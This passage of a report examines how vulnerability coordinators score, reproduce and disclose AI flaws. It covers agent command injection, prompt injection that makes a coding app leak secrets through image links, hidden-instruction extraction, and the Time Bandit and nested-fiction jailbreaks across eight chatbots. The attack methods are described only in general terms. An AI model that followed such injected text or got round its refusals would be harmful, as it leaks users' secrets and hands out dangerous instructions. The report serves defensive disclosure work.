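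Itamar Yochpaz reported the flaw, CVE-2026-2256, to CERT/CC, which notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and received no reply. CERT/CC published the flaw on 2 March, 46 days later, without a patch. ModelScope's status is Unknown.

The CVE record describes the flaw as "command injection", a type much older than language models. The description covers the filter but not the model's susceptibility to malicious instructions, which is probably why the case was easy to classify. The flaw would be the same if the model were replaced with a dummy that printed the attacker's command. CERT/CC also recommends changes to the software around the model, namely replacing the list of forbidden patterns with a strict list of permitted commands, running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated area with limited access), and giving it as few privileges as possible.

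Even if ModelScope followed all of this advice, the model would still obey the sentence in the text file, but the attacker could use only the permitted commands. The agent would also be less useful, since many programming tasks require commands that nobody thought to put on the list. OWASP makes the same distinction as CERT/CC, treating prompt injection as one possible trigger and the excessive functions, permissions or autonomy as the vulnerability. The same limits also protect against model errors that occur without an attacker.

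An earlier case had a more cooperative vendor. PandasAI is a Python library that turns ordinary-language questions about data into code. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes how someone with access to the chat prompt could make the library run their own code. The maker, SinaptikAI, responded by adding security settings.

An attacker can do damage without running commands. According to *CVE-2026-14898*, a record published by Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS automatically loaded images from the internet when a model's answer linked to them. An attacker who had planted text in something Codex read could make the model write an image link with secret data, such as a password for another service, in the address. When the app fetched the image, it sent the secret to the attacker's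 server without the user clicking anything. The record attributes the flaw to the app, as NVIDIA would, even though OpenAI makes both the app and the model.

Some developers of agents now use several such limits at once. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, by the security company Expel, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval for sensitive operations, checks instructions for signs of harm, and runs commands in a tool isolated from the rest of the computer and the network. Expel also advises businesses to set their own fixed rules, such as blocking destructive commands regardless of the model's output.

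Prompt injection has fitted into the CVE system more easily than adversarial examples have. The Common Weakness Enumeration has a separate category, CWE-1427, for software that fails to neutralise untrusted text before passing it to a language model. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page run by Luxembourg's response centre, listed 29 CVE records in that category in November 2026, compared with six for recognition systems that mishandle adversarial inputs. In one of the newest, a logged-in user of OpsTree REMS could prompt the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The case is borderline, since the harm did not come from an ordinary permission and a dummy model would have nothing to reveal. The flaw still received a CVE ID because it occurred in a named product with a version number.

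### How many notes fall in each class

The table gives a rough count from CERT/CC's published lists for January to early July 2024, all of 2025, and January to 1 October 2026, except 3 to 10 June and 17 July to 6 August 2026.

| Class | 2024 (part) | 2025 | 2026 (part) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model behaviour | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

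The two infrastructure notes from 2024 cover LeftoverLocals and Keras. Those from 2025 cover PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, and Langchaingo, which connects programs written in Go to models. The 2026 infrastructure notes include four on SGLang and one on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which wrote code from the internet to disk before asking the user for consent. The behaviour class consists of the Retell note and the two jailbreak notes.

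These classes are based largely on the notes' titles, and a few notes could be classed differently. Sentry Seer, an AI agent that looks for the causes of software errors, is in the prompt injection row because, according to its note's title, attacker-controlled input ran in a privileged environment. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, is in the infrastructure row because its note's title lists conventional flaws, though deceiving a model could be one way to reach them.

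The lack of behaviour notes in 2026 is more surprising than the growth in infrastructure notes. The lists leave out any reports that CERT/CC declined, so this lack doesn't show that people stopped finding or reporting jailbreaks. The growth also needs some caution, since a third of the 2026 infrastructure notes concern one product.

### Scoring a memory leak and a jailbreak

CERT/CC no longer publishes CVSS scores, but other organisations do. In CVSS version 3.1 an analyst chooses from a few options for each rating, and each option has a fixed number. If the flaw affects only the component that contains it, the base score comes from two sums:

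$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \big[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other four variables determine exploitability and describe where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether a user must do something. The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place, or zero if the impact is zero.

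Vumetric's *CVE-2023-4969* rates LeftoverLocals as a local attack with low complexity, low privileges required, high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. If no user has to take part, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83. The total of 5.43 rounds up to 5.5. An analyst could also argue that the leak crosses a security boundary between users, which changes the formula and raises the score to 6.5. Both scores are Medium, which is also AMD's rating. Analysts might disagree by a point, but every scoring question has a sensible answer for this flaw.

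The jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to forge a prescription is much harder to score. Suppose that anyone can use the chatbot over the internet without an account. The attacker can be anywhere, needs no privileges and needs no help from a victim, so if the attack is also simple the exploitability is 3.89, more than twice that of the memory leak. The impact depends on how the analyst understands "integrity":

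| View of the jailbreak's impact | Rating for integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot leaked no data, changed none and still works | None | 0.0 |
| The attacker altered some of the chatbot's behaviour | Low | 5.3 |
| The attacker defeated the control that mattered | High | 7.5 |

These analysts are all assessing the same flaw, and none of them has made a mistake. The score leaves out the harm, a forged prescription in a pharmacy, because CVSS measures effects on the computer system. Two jailbreaks with the same ratings would get the same score even if one produced rude jokes and the other produced instructions for a weapon.

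Attack complexity is also less meaningful for chatbots, because an attacker can retry a prompt that fails. CVSS rates complexity as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the randomness of a chatbot's answers seems to qualify. But a prompt that works one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, so a low success rate may delay the attacker by only a few minutes. Rating complexity as high anyway would lower the middle score in the table from 5.3 to 3.7.

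Prompt injection is easier to score, although the score depends heavily on how the software is deployed. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-12366* gives the PandasAI flaw a score of 9.8, based on high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability and no user interaction. That makes sense for a chat prompt on a public website. If an agent does harm only when its user asks it to read a malicious document, user interaction is required and the score falls to 8.8. If a sandbox also reduces all three losses to low, the score falls to 6.3.

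SSVC uses a decision tree instead of a calculated score. CISA publishes answers to three of its questions for many CVE records: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether success gives the attacker total or only partial control of the software. The answers were none, yes and total for PandasAI, and proof of concept, no and partial for the assistant that revealed its hidden instructions. LeftoverLocals would probably get the same answers as the assistant, because an exploit exists but the attacker must already have a program on the machine and can only read data.

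The jailbreak is hard to assess on all three questions. A published jailbreak is already a proof of concept, but evidence of real use may exist only in the developer's logs. An attacker can automate the prompt, but the automation question is meant to identify flaws that could spread quickly across many victims' machines, and here every attempt goes to the same company's service. Technical impact depends on which component the analyst is assessing. A universal jailbreak might defeat nearly all of the model's refusals and still give the attacker no control over the servers it runs on.

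SSVC's questions for coordinators work better, because most of them, such as whether the report is credible, apply to a jailbreak as they do to any other flaw. The coordinator's decision tree also includes the effect on public safety, which distinguishes a jailbreak that produces rude jokes from one that helps someone build a weapon. CERT/CC can use these answers to decide whether to take the case, but they don't help a company decide whether to stop using the chatbot.

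Severity scores are also a poor guide to what attackers do. The PandasAI flaw scores 9.8 out of 10, but Exploit Intel lists it at 0.059 on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, an estimated chance of about 6% that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. That is still higher than the estimate for roughly nine in ten other flaws. *CVE-2024-12366 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw on NVD, lists its status as "Awaiting Analysis".

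### AI software in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes flaws in AI infrastructure. In May 2025 the agency added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen. One of Langflow's web functions checked whether Python code was valid, but the check could run parts of that code. The function did not require a login, so a stranger could take over a Langflow server with a single request, without involving a model. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, and CISA gave federal civilian agencies three weeks to deal with it.

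One entry shows that attackers are interested in AI software, but is a poor guide to how often they succeed. Expel reviewed the evidence of exploitation for flaws in AI products such as Claude and the workflow builder Flowise, and described the headlines in the review's title as scarier than the reality.

The catalogue is even less informative about model behaviour. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. The Retell flaw has no CVE ID and no update, so CISA could not list it even if criminals were using the service for fraudulent calls.

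## Reproducing a flaw that does not appear every time

An analyst confirmed the bug in Tarn's image library by opening one malformed file. If version 3.2 had not crashed, the analyst would have had good reason to doubt the report. A single failed test is weaker evidence against a report of a chatbot jailbreak, because a jailbreak that fails on the first attempt may work on the fourth. The company that runs the chatbot may also change it between attempts. CERT/CC ran into these problems with a jailbreak called Time Bandit, the subject of a vulnerability note it published on 30 January 2025.

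### Why CERT/CC tests reports

According to CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, a report is only an assertion, and replicating its main claims is an important step in handling a case. A coordinator that skips this step can waste the time of every vendor it contacts, and a vendor that has investigated one false report may take the next one less seriously. Vendors may repeat the test themselves even after the coordinator has replicated the claims.

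CERT/CC treats a report as credible if the vendor confirms the flaw, or if an analyst who is neither the finder nor the vendor does. If nobody has confirmed it, the analyst considers whether the report gives steps for reproducing the flaw, and whether it is vague about versions or exaggerates the impact. Analysts initially presume that a report is credible, because CERT/CC would rather do extra work on a bad report than reject a good one.

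Some of these signs are misleading for models. CERT/CC is wary of reports that claim a dire impact for a flaw that was trivial to find, since the easily found serious bugs in established products have usually been fixed. But many jailbreaks require only typing, and some of them produce dangerous answers. A finder may also be vague about the model version because the operator doesn't show it. A good jailbreak report can therefore look like a poor software report, so a successful test matters more.

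### The Time Bandit note

David Kuszmar, an AI researcher, found Time Bandit in November 2024. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, Kuszmar tried unsuccessfully to reach OpenAI before reporting the flaw through VINCE. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that runs its bug bounty. OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from that programme when it opened in 2023. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, at the end of its default period.

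The jailbreak exploits GPT-4o's poor ability to tell the current date. The user sets the conversation in a historical period, either in the chat itself or through ChatGPT's web search, and then moves gradually to a forbidden subject. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) lists possible results that include instructions for making weapons or drugs, as well as mass-produced phishing emails and malware.

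CERT/CC wrote that it had replicated the jailbreak "several times in a row". ChatGPT removed the analyst's prompt, stating that it violated usage policies, but still answered it. An analyst who mistook the removal notice for a refusal would have recorded a failed attempt and missed the flaw. CERT/CC's description could encourage that mistake by describing removal as the result of the user letting the historical setting lapse.

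The attack also worked better for CERT/CC when the conversation was set in the 1800s or 1900s, although the news site BleepingComputer got malware instructions from one set in 1789. A finder who tries one century and an analyst who tries another could therefore get different results and both report them accurately. Other attacks are also sensitive to their settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two families of jailbreak on three open models and argue that researchers should publish how much an attack's success rate varies across its settings, as well as the rate itself.

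CERT/CC did not state how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, which build of GPT-4o it tested, or how it decided that an answer counted as a success. If "several" means five successes in five attempts, the true success rate is very probably above 55%, because a jailbreak with a lower rate would do this less than 5% of the time. Three successes in three attempts would only support a rate above 37%. Five successes in a row would be much weaker evidence if the analyst picked them from a longer series, since a jailbreak that works half the time has a 25% chance of producing such a run somewhere in 20 attempts.

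It is also unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw when the note was published. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated it, and quoted a company spokesperson's thanks for the report. BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked on the morning of publication. The note's vendor section lists OpenAI's status as Unknown and records no statement from the company, even though the note quotes its spokesperson.

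The machine-readable version of the note is even less specific. CERT/CC lists the two routes, direct prompting and web search, as separate vulnerabilities, but the section for affected products is empty. The format supports only "affected" and "not affected", so OpenAI's "Unknown" status is missing from this version.

### What can change between two tests

Part of the variation is deliberate, because a language model selects its words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects less likely words. Near zero, a given prompt tends to produce nearly the same answer every time, while at a higher temperature the same prompt may produce a refusal, then a harmful answer, then another refusal.

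In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. Two testers using different temperatures could therefore agree on the average and disagree about the prompt in a report. ChatGPT's users cannot choose the temperature, so a finder cannot include it in the report.

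The model can change too. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)*, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 29 January 2025, the day before CERT/CC published its note. The analysts may have tested one version while readers were using another. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT again in March, and Willison complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes consisted of a single tweet.

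An operator can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its model. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe a January 2026 change to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) of GPT-5.2 Instant, made without renaming the model. OpenAI offers developers "chat-latest", a label for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, so two tests of it a month apart may be tests of different models.

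Nobody can now repeat CERT/CC's test in ChatGPT, because OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o there on 13 February that year. OpenAI left the model available to developers through its programming interface, but a test there may not include the filters and search function in the original case. Longpre and colleagues point out that online software has long had a similar problem, since users can't see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the operator fixes it.

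Outsiders have difficulty separating a model from its filters because they see only the combined result. ChatGPT's tendency to remove a prompt but still answer it suggests that one component screened the prompt while another wrote the answer. If OpenAI had made the filter stricter, Time Bandit might have stopped working in ChatGPT but still worked on the same model in another company's product without that filter.

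Finally, two people may use the same chatbot with different settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explain that every account has its own chats, memory, settings and subscription, and that users can choose the chatbot's tone. A finder whose account has months of saved memories and an analyst with a new account are not testing quite the same system. Time Bandit's direct route worked without logging in, so an analyst could test it without any account history, but its search route required an account.

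### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that a jailbreak works with the same probability $p$ on every attempt and that the attempts don't influence one another. The probability that an analyst sees no success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{no success}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, 20 attempts all fail with probability $0.95^{20} = 0.36$, so a careful analyst who tries 20 times would conclude that a genuine report was wrong more than a third of the time. If it works 30% of the time, that probability falls to $0.7^{20} = 0.0008$, so 20 failures are strong evidence that the jailbreak doesn't work that often on the system the analyst is testing.

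To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the analyst needs enough attempts to make the probability of none less than 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 5% this gives 58.4, so the analyst needs 59 attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 20 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
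| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |

SC Media cites an estimate by the firm Pillar Security that jailbreaks succeed about 20% of the time. At that rate, fourteen independent attempts would give about a 96% chance of at least one success. But the estimate is an average over many kinds of attack, and the rate for any particular one may differ widely.

A single clear success proves that the flaw exists, at least in that version on that day. Failures can only put a limit on how often it appears, and after 20 failures in a row that limit is still about 14%, at 95% confidence. SecurityWeek once failed to reproduce some jailbreaks on ChatGPT-4o and wrote that this indicated OpenAI had patched them. That may have been right, but a jailbreak that had always worked only occasionally could produce the same result. Checking a vendor's claim to have fixed a flaw is difficult for the same reason. An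 analyst who wants to be 95% sure that the rate has dropped below 5% needs 59 failures in a row.

Coordinators can't ignore a flaw that appears in 5% of attempts, since an attacker can keep trying. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, the model complied with none. They then sent each one 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. One researcher informally judged that about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

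The formula doesn't hold for attempts in one long conversation, because they influence each other, so each attempt should start in a new one. It can also be wrong when applied to an average across requests, because success rates differ between them. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a jailbreak called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests when the model, Vicuna, gave one answer to each. If every request had the same 32% chance, five answers to each would have raised the figure to 85%. The actual figure was 66%, probably because some requests were much easier than others. An average rate can mislead an analyst who tests only one request, so a report should give results for each.

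The finder's number of attempts is as useful as the analyst's, because it helps the analyst judge whether a failure to reproduce the flaw is bad luck or a sign that the two tests differed. Suppose the finder reports that the odd-looking text made a chatbot explain how to forge a prescription in three out of ten conversations, and the analyst gets no successes in 20. If both were testing the same system in the same way, all three successes would fall among the finder's ten attempts only about 3% of the time. The analyst should suspect that something differs, such as the version, the account or the way they count successes. If the finder had one success in ten, the chance would be one in three, and bad luck could easily explain the analyst's result.

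If a jailbreak like Time Bandit takes six messages to set up, an analyst has to send 354 messages to make 59 attempts on one chatbot. The operator may also suspend the analyst's account for repeatedly requesting forbidden material. Software that runs the conversations and scores the answers would help, but AISIRT has remarked on a lack of tools for its work.

### Deciding whether an answer counts

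A crash is easy to recognise, but someone has to read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it breaks the rules. For Chouldechova and colleagues, the real criterion would be an expert's decision on whether the answer violates the company's policy. In practice, a "judge", which can be a person or a program, scores the answers, and it is often a highly imperfect substitute for the expert.

The choice of judge can change the result completely. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 50 requests 100 times each, they scored the answers in several ways:

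| Way of scoring the answers | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No answer-refusing phrase from a fixed list | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A larger language model following written criteria | 50% |
| One researcher's reading | About 42% |

The phrase list overstates an attack's success rate because any answer that is not a refusal counts as a success, even nonsense. In the same study, the researchers translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. This attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by the phrase list and 2.7% when judged by the larger model. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

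A more sophisticated judge can be more lenient. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while the larger model put its success rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues tested only three small models and did not check either judge against independent human labels. They also leave open whether repeated sampling reveals harmful behaviour that training had only made less likely, or mostly produces garbled answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Their study is better evidence that scoring methods disagree than it is for any particular success rate.

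In the Time Bandit case, ChatGPT's removal notice gave CERT/CC some outside support, since OpenAI's system had classified the prompt as a violation. But ChatGPT might have given a harmless answer to the forbidden prompt, such as a history lesson, and CERT/CC did not say how it would have scored that.

An analyst can reduce the problem by writing down what counts as a success before testing. For the prescription jailbreak, an attempt might count only if the answer contains at least one specific step that a forger could follow. A second person could then score the answers without knowing the first person's decisions. It is harder to tell whether the steps would work, and for a weapon or a drug the analyst could not safely or legally find out. A wrong answer may still violate a policy, but it does less harm.

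### What to write down

A useful report of a model flaw must let another person repeat the test and compare results. The table lists what that requires and how well two reporting forms cover it.

| What the analyst needs | CERT/CC's form | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompts, in order | Proof of concept, "if possible" | Reproduction steps, optional |
| Number of attempts, including failures | No field | Reliability statistics, optional |
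| Model version and date of the test | Version, or "unknown"; no date | System and time, required |
| Login, memory, search and other settings | Free text about conditions for an attack | Location, optional |
| Session identifier | No field | Optional |
| Rule for counting a success | No field | Reference to the broken policy, optional |

FLARE-AI is closer to what a coordinator needs, but a completed form can still be vague. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues published gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", with no count, and identifies the affected system with a single option that covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its Playground, a page for trying out models.

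CERT/CC could get most of the missing information by adding a few sentences to the instructions for its existing text boxes. A finder might then write that the jailbreak worked in three of ten new conversations on 4 March, without logging in, and attach all ten conversations. The failed attempts matter because someone who tries enough times will usually succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A report that contains only the successful conversation looks the same whether the finder made one attempt or 392.

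The analyst's own record needs the same details, plus the scoring rule, who applied it, and the planned number of attempts. Without a planned number, an analyst may stop as soon as the jailbreak works, or give up when time runs out. A published note could give the most important figures in one sentence, so that a company could later compare new results with them to see whether its chatbot had improved.

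### When the analyst cannot reproduce the flaw

When an analyst can't reproduce a flaw, CERT/CC usually advises going back to the finder promptly, explaining exactly what the analyst tried, and putting the report on hold until the finder answers. For a jailbreak, the analyst might write "no success in 20 new conversations, not logged in" so that the finder can see which conditions were tested. The operator may change the model while the report is on hold. The finder's evidence may also be inconclusive, because anyone can edit a transcript or a screenshot. CERT/CC accepts images only as a supplement to a written description.

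The vendor has much better evidence. It can look up the conversation in its logs, see which filters were active, and perhaps run the old version again. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted better ways to identify a session, such as an automatically generated link, than a box for typing its number. An analyst who has failed to reproduce a jailbreak can still proceed if the vendor confirms it, because CERT/CC accepts that as sufficient. But the vendor has an interest in the outcome and may not reply or look very hard.

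*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report to OpenAI's bug bounty that ChatGPT had produced what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. Reviewers first closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof. After a wider internal review, OpenAI reopened it, said that the underlying technical issue "occurred only in narrow conditions", gave it the highest priority and paid Uzonyi $2,000. This is Uzonyi's own account, but Uzonyi also reports that OpenAI did not confirm that the information was authentic or belonged to another user.

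In this case, the model may have made up the evidence, a problem that ordinary software rarely raises. A chatbot can write a convincing medical record for a patient who doesn't exist. It can also invent a system prompt when someone asks for its hidden instructions. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that this had happened in a 2025 case. Uzonyi suggests that detailed and consistent personal data should prompt the vendor to check its records before it closes a report. This is sensible because a vendor with access to the logs can check with little effort, although the detail itself proves little, since models are good at producing it.

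A coordinator without access to the logs has weaker methods. It can ask for the same secret in many new conversations, because invented text tends to change between conversations while a real system prompt should stay much the same. The test is not conclusive, since a model may repeat invented text and a real leak may happen only once. For a suspected leak between users, an analyst could store a long random code in one account and look for it from another. The model could not plausibly guess the code, so finding it would confirm the leak. Failing to find it would prove little if the leak occurs only in narrow conditions.

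CERT/CC could also publish a report that it hasn't reproduced, since it doesn't need the vendor's reply to do so. Its guidance allows an analyst who can't reproduce a flaw to give weight to the finder's reputation. However, its preference for believing doubtful reports makes more sense at intake, where a mistake wastes a few hours of an analyst's time, than at publication, where a false claim about a company's product may stay online for years. If the flaw is real but has no fix, attackers can also learn what to try from the published note. This matters less for a jailbreak that is already circulating on social media, and including the number of failed attempts in the note would at least let readers judge for themselves.

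The remaining option is to close the case. CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines* reserve the right to decline reports, especially those that lack information, and CERT/CC recommends giving the finder a summary of the analysis and a chance to appeal. VulnCheck, a company that also coordinates disclosures, says in *Report a Vulnerability* that it may close a case if neither it nor the supplier can validate the flaw "after reasonable attempts". For software, a few attempts are usually reasonable. But if VulnCheck and the supplier each tried a jailbreak with a 5% success rate 20 times, every attempt would fail about one time in eight, and VulnCheck could close a correct report.

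## Notifying many vendors about one jailbreak

A jailbreak that works on one chatbot may also work on its competitors. When it does, the coordinator has to contact several companies, and none of them can fix the flaw for the others. CERT/CC published a case like this on 25 April 2025 as VU#667211. It named eight chatbots and received one reply that it could publish.

### Two jailbreaks, eight chatbots

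The case combined jailbreak reports from David Kuszmar, who had also found Time Bandit, and Jacob Liddle. In Kuszmar's jailbreak, which he called Inception, the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then sets a second scenario inside it where the chatbot behaves as though it had no safety rules. In Liddle's, the user first asks the chatbot how it should *not* reply to a certain request. The user then asks it to answer normally, and moves back and forth between forbidden questions and ordinary ones. In the machine-readable version of the note, CERT/CC adds that the attacker poses as another AI.

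Both jailbreaks worked on several services with "almost the exact same syntax", according to CERT/CC. Inception affected OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of these except Meta AI.

CERT/CC gave no success rate for any of these 15 combinations of jailbreak and chatbot. A product could be on the list whether the jailbreak worked every time or only once. How the analysts scored answers matters too, as Nguyen and colleagues found with DeepInception, an older attack that also nests one fictional scene in another.

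### Why the same text works on different models

CERT/CC concluded that the two jailbreaks pointed to a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems, but did not explain where the weakness comes from. A simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s illustrates part of the explanation. It takes 784 pixels as input, with an average absolute weight of 0.05, and an attacker can flip the label of a 3 that scores +2.0 by moving each pixel slightly against the sign of its weight.

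Suppose another team trains its own classifier on different pictures of 3s and 8s. Its weights will differ, but they will also have much in common, because both classifiers have to notice the strokes that distinguish the two digits. The attacker has never seen this classifier and simply reuses the altered picture. Each pixel whose weight has the same sign in both classifiers lowers the score again, and each pixel whose sign differs raises it. If the weights are of similar size and the signs agree for a fraction $q$ of the pixels, a change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel lowers the second classifier's score by

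$$\varepsilon \times 784 \times 0.05 \times (2q - 1)$$

If the signs agree on 80% of the pixels, the drop is about $23.5\,\varepsilon$. A 3 that scores +2.0 on the second classifier then flips when $\varepsilon$ is just over 0.085, or about 22 brightness steps out of 255, compared with about 13 for the classifier the attack was designed for. If the signs agree on only half the pixels, the effects cancel and the attack does not transfer. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on how much the two models have learned in common.

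Different companies train their chatbots on much of the same public text. They also teach them to refuse using similar kinds of examples, many of which are blunt requests for something forbidden. The chatbots are therefore likely to have similar gaps in how they handle requests that look unlike those examples.

Inception and Liddle's jailbreak also use abilities that every developer wants a chatbot to have. Novelists and teachers benefit from a chatbot that can stay inside a story or discuss what a bad answer would look like. Neither jailbreak requires access to a model's weights, so little in them is specific to one model. An odd-looking string that a program has found by testing thousands of variations on one model depends more on that model's details, so it would probably transfer less reliably to other models.

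Some jailbreaks may work on several vendors' products because those products share underlying models. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a jailbreak that works on both ChatGPT and Copilot may exploit a single weakness.

Evidence since 2025 suggests that the weakness persists. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. Attack success rates reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant. This is good evidence that the chatbots share a weakness, but weaker evidence that a single prompt transfers between them, because a tester with several turns can adapt to each chatbot's answers.

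Coordinators have had to deal with single jailbreaks that work on many vendors' chatbots. In 2022, Lohn and Hoffman had thought that machine-learning vulnerabilities might often be specific to one user, because many systems adapt to their owners. For example, an image that unlocks one person's phone might not unlock another phone of the same model. That may still be right for face recognition.

### Fifty days' notice for some, seventeen for one

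CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025 and two more later. The note gives a separate status for each jailbreak.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Inception | Liddle's jailbreak | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not Affected | Unknown | 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
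| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The first five vendors had slightly more than CERT/CC's default of 45 days. Meta had a week less, and X had well under half. By the time CERT/CC contacted X, DeepSeek had already replied.

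CERT/CC did not give a reason for the late notices. Analysts may have tested Meta AI and Grok later than the others, or had trouble finding someone to contact. Grok's entry is for X, the social network where many people use it, although xAI develops the model.

A coordinator can hardly give each company its own publication date in such a case, because describing the jailbreak for one chatbot reveals it for all of them. CERT/CC had to choose between giving X, the newest participant, the full 45 days and keeping a date that suited the rest. Waiting for X would have delayed the note until 23 May, when the first five companies would have had 78 days.

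The short notice probably did less harm here than it would have with ordinary software. CERT/CC described both techniques in general terms and left out the prompts, so readers did not get a finished attack. An operator can also change an online chatbot for every user at once. But if X needed to retrain its model, 17 days would have been of little use, and even 50 might not have been enough.

### Reading the vendor table

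CERT/CC wrote that both jailbreaks affect Microsoft's Copilot, but the table has no entry for Microsoft, so a reader can't tell whether CERT/CC notified the company. Perhaps the analysts regarded Copilot as OpenAI's responsibility because it runs on OpenAI's model. That would resemble the vertical supply chain of Tarn's image library, where one company writes the fix and the others pass it on. The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft adds its own instructions and filters to the model and could have blocked the jailbreaks without waiting for OpenAI.

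The text lists DeepSeek's chatbot as affected by both jailbreaks, but the table gives its status as Not Affected for Inception and Unknown for Liddle's. The company's statement explains the difference. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

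DeepSeek objected to how the jailbreak was classified but did not deny that it worked. "Not Affected" was the status closest to this position, though it was probably wrong under CERT/CC's guidance for vendors, since the note lists the chatbot as affected. When Google took a similar position on Keras in 2024, CERT/CC attached an addendum with its own view, but it attached none to DeepSeek's entry.

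As with Time Bandit, CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the note omits every company marked Unknown. That leaves only DeepSeek, listed as "not affected", even though the title of the same entry gives DeepSeek as an example of a service that Inception can get past.

CERT/CC wrote under "Solution" that "various affected vendors have provided statements on the issue" and had altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note's vendor table contains only one statement, from a company listed as Not Affected, and lists no statement received from the other six. Vendors may have written privately in the case discussion and declined to have anything published, or the sentence under "Solution" could be a mistake. Either way, customers can't tell from the note whether Gemini or Claude had changed.

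### A coordinator's leverage

CERT/CC cannot force a vendor to respond, so for ordinary software it relies on other forms of pressure. Customers see that their supplier's status is Unknown and ask why. Once the flaw has a CVE ID, scanning tools flag it every time they run. The publication date gives the vendor a reason to have a patch ready.

Vendors faced little of this pressure over VU#667211. CERT/CC's data file for the note has no CVE IDs and no severity score, so scanners had nothing to look for. Most people who use chatbots don't read vulnerability notes, and the likely victims of a jailbreak, such as the targets of a phishing campaign, may not be customers of the chatbot's maker. Six companies were marked Unknown, so none stood out for saying nothing. A company that marked itself Affected would have admitted to a flaw it might not be able to remove.

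The threat of publication was also weaker than usual, because people already post jailbreaks on social media and the vendors had good reason to expect more of them whatever CERT/CC did.

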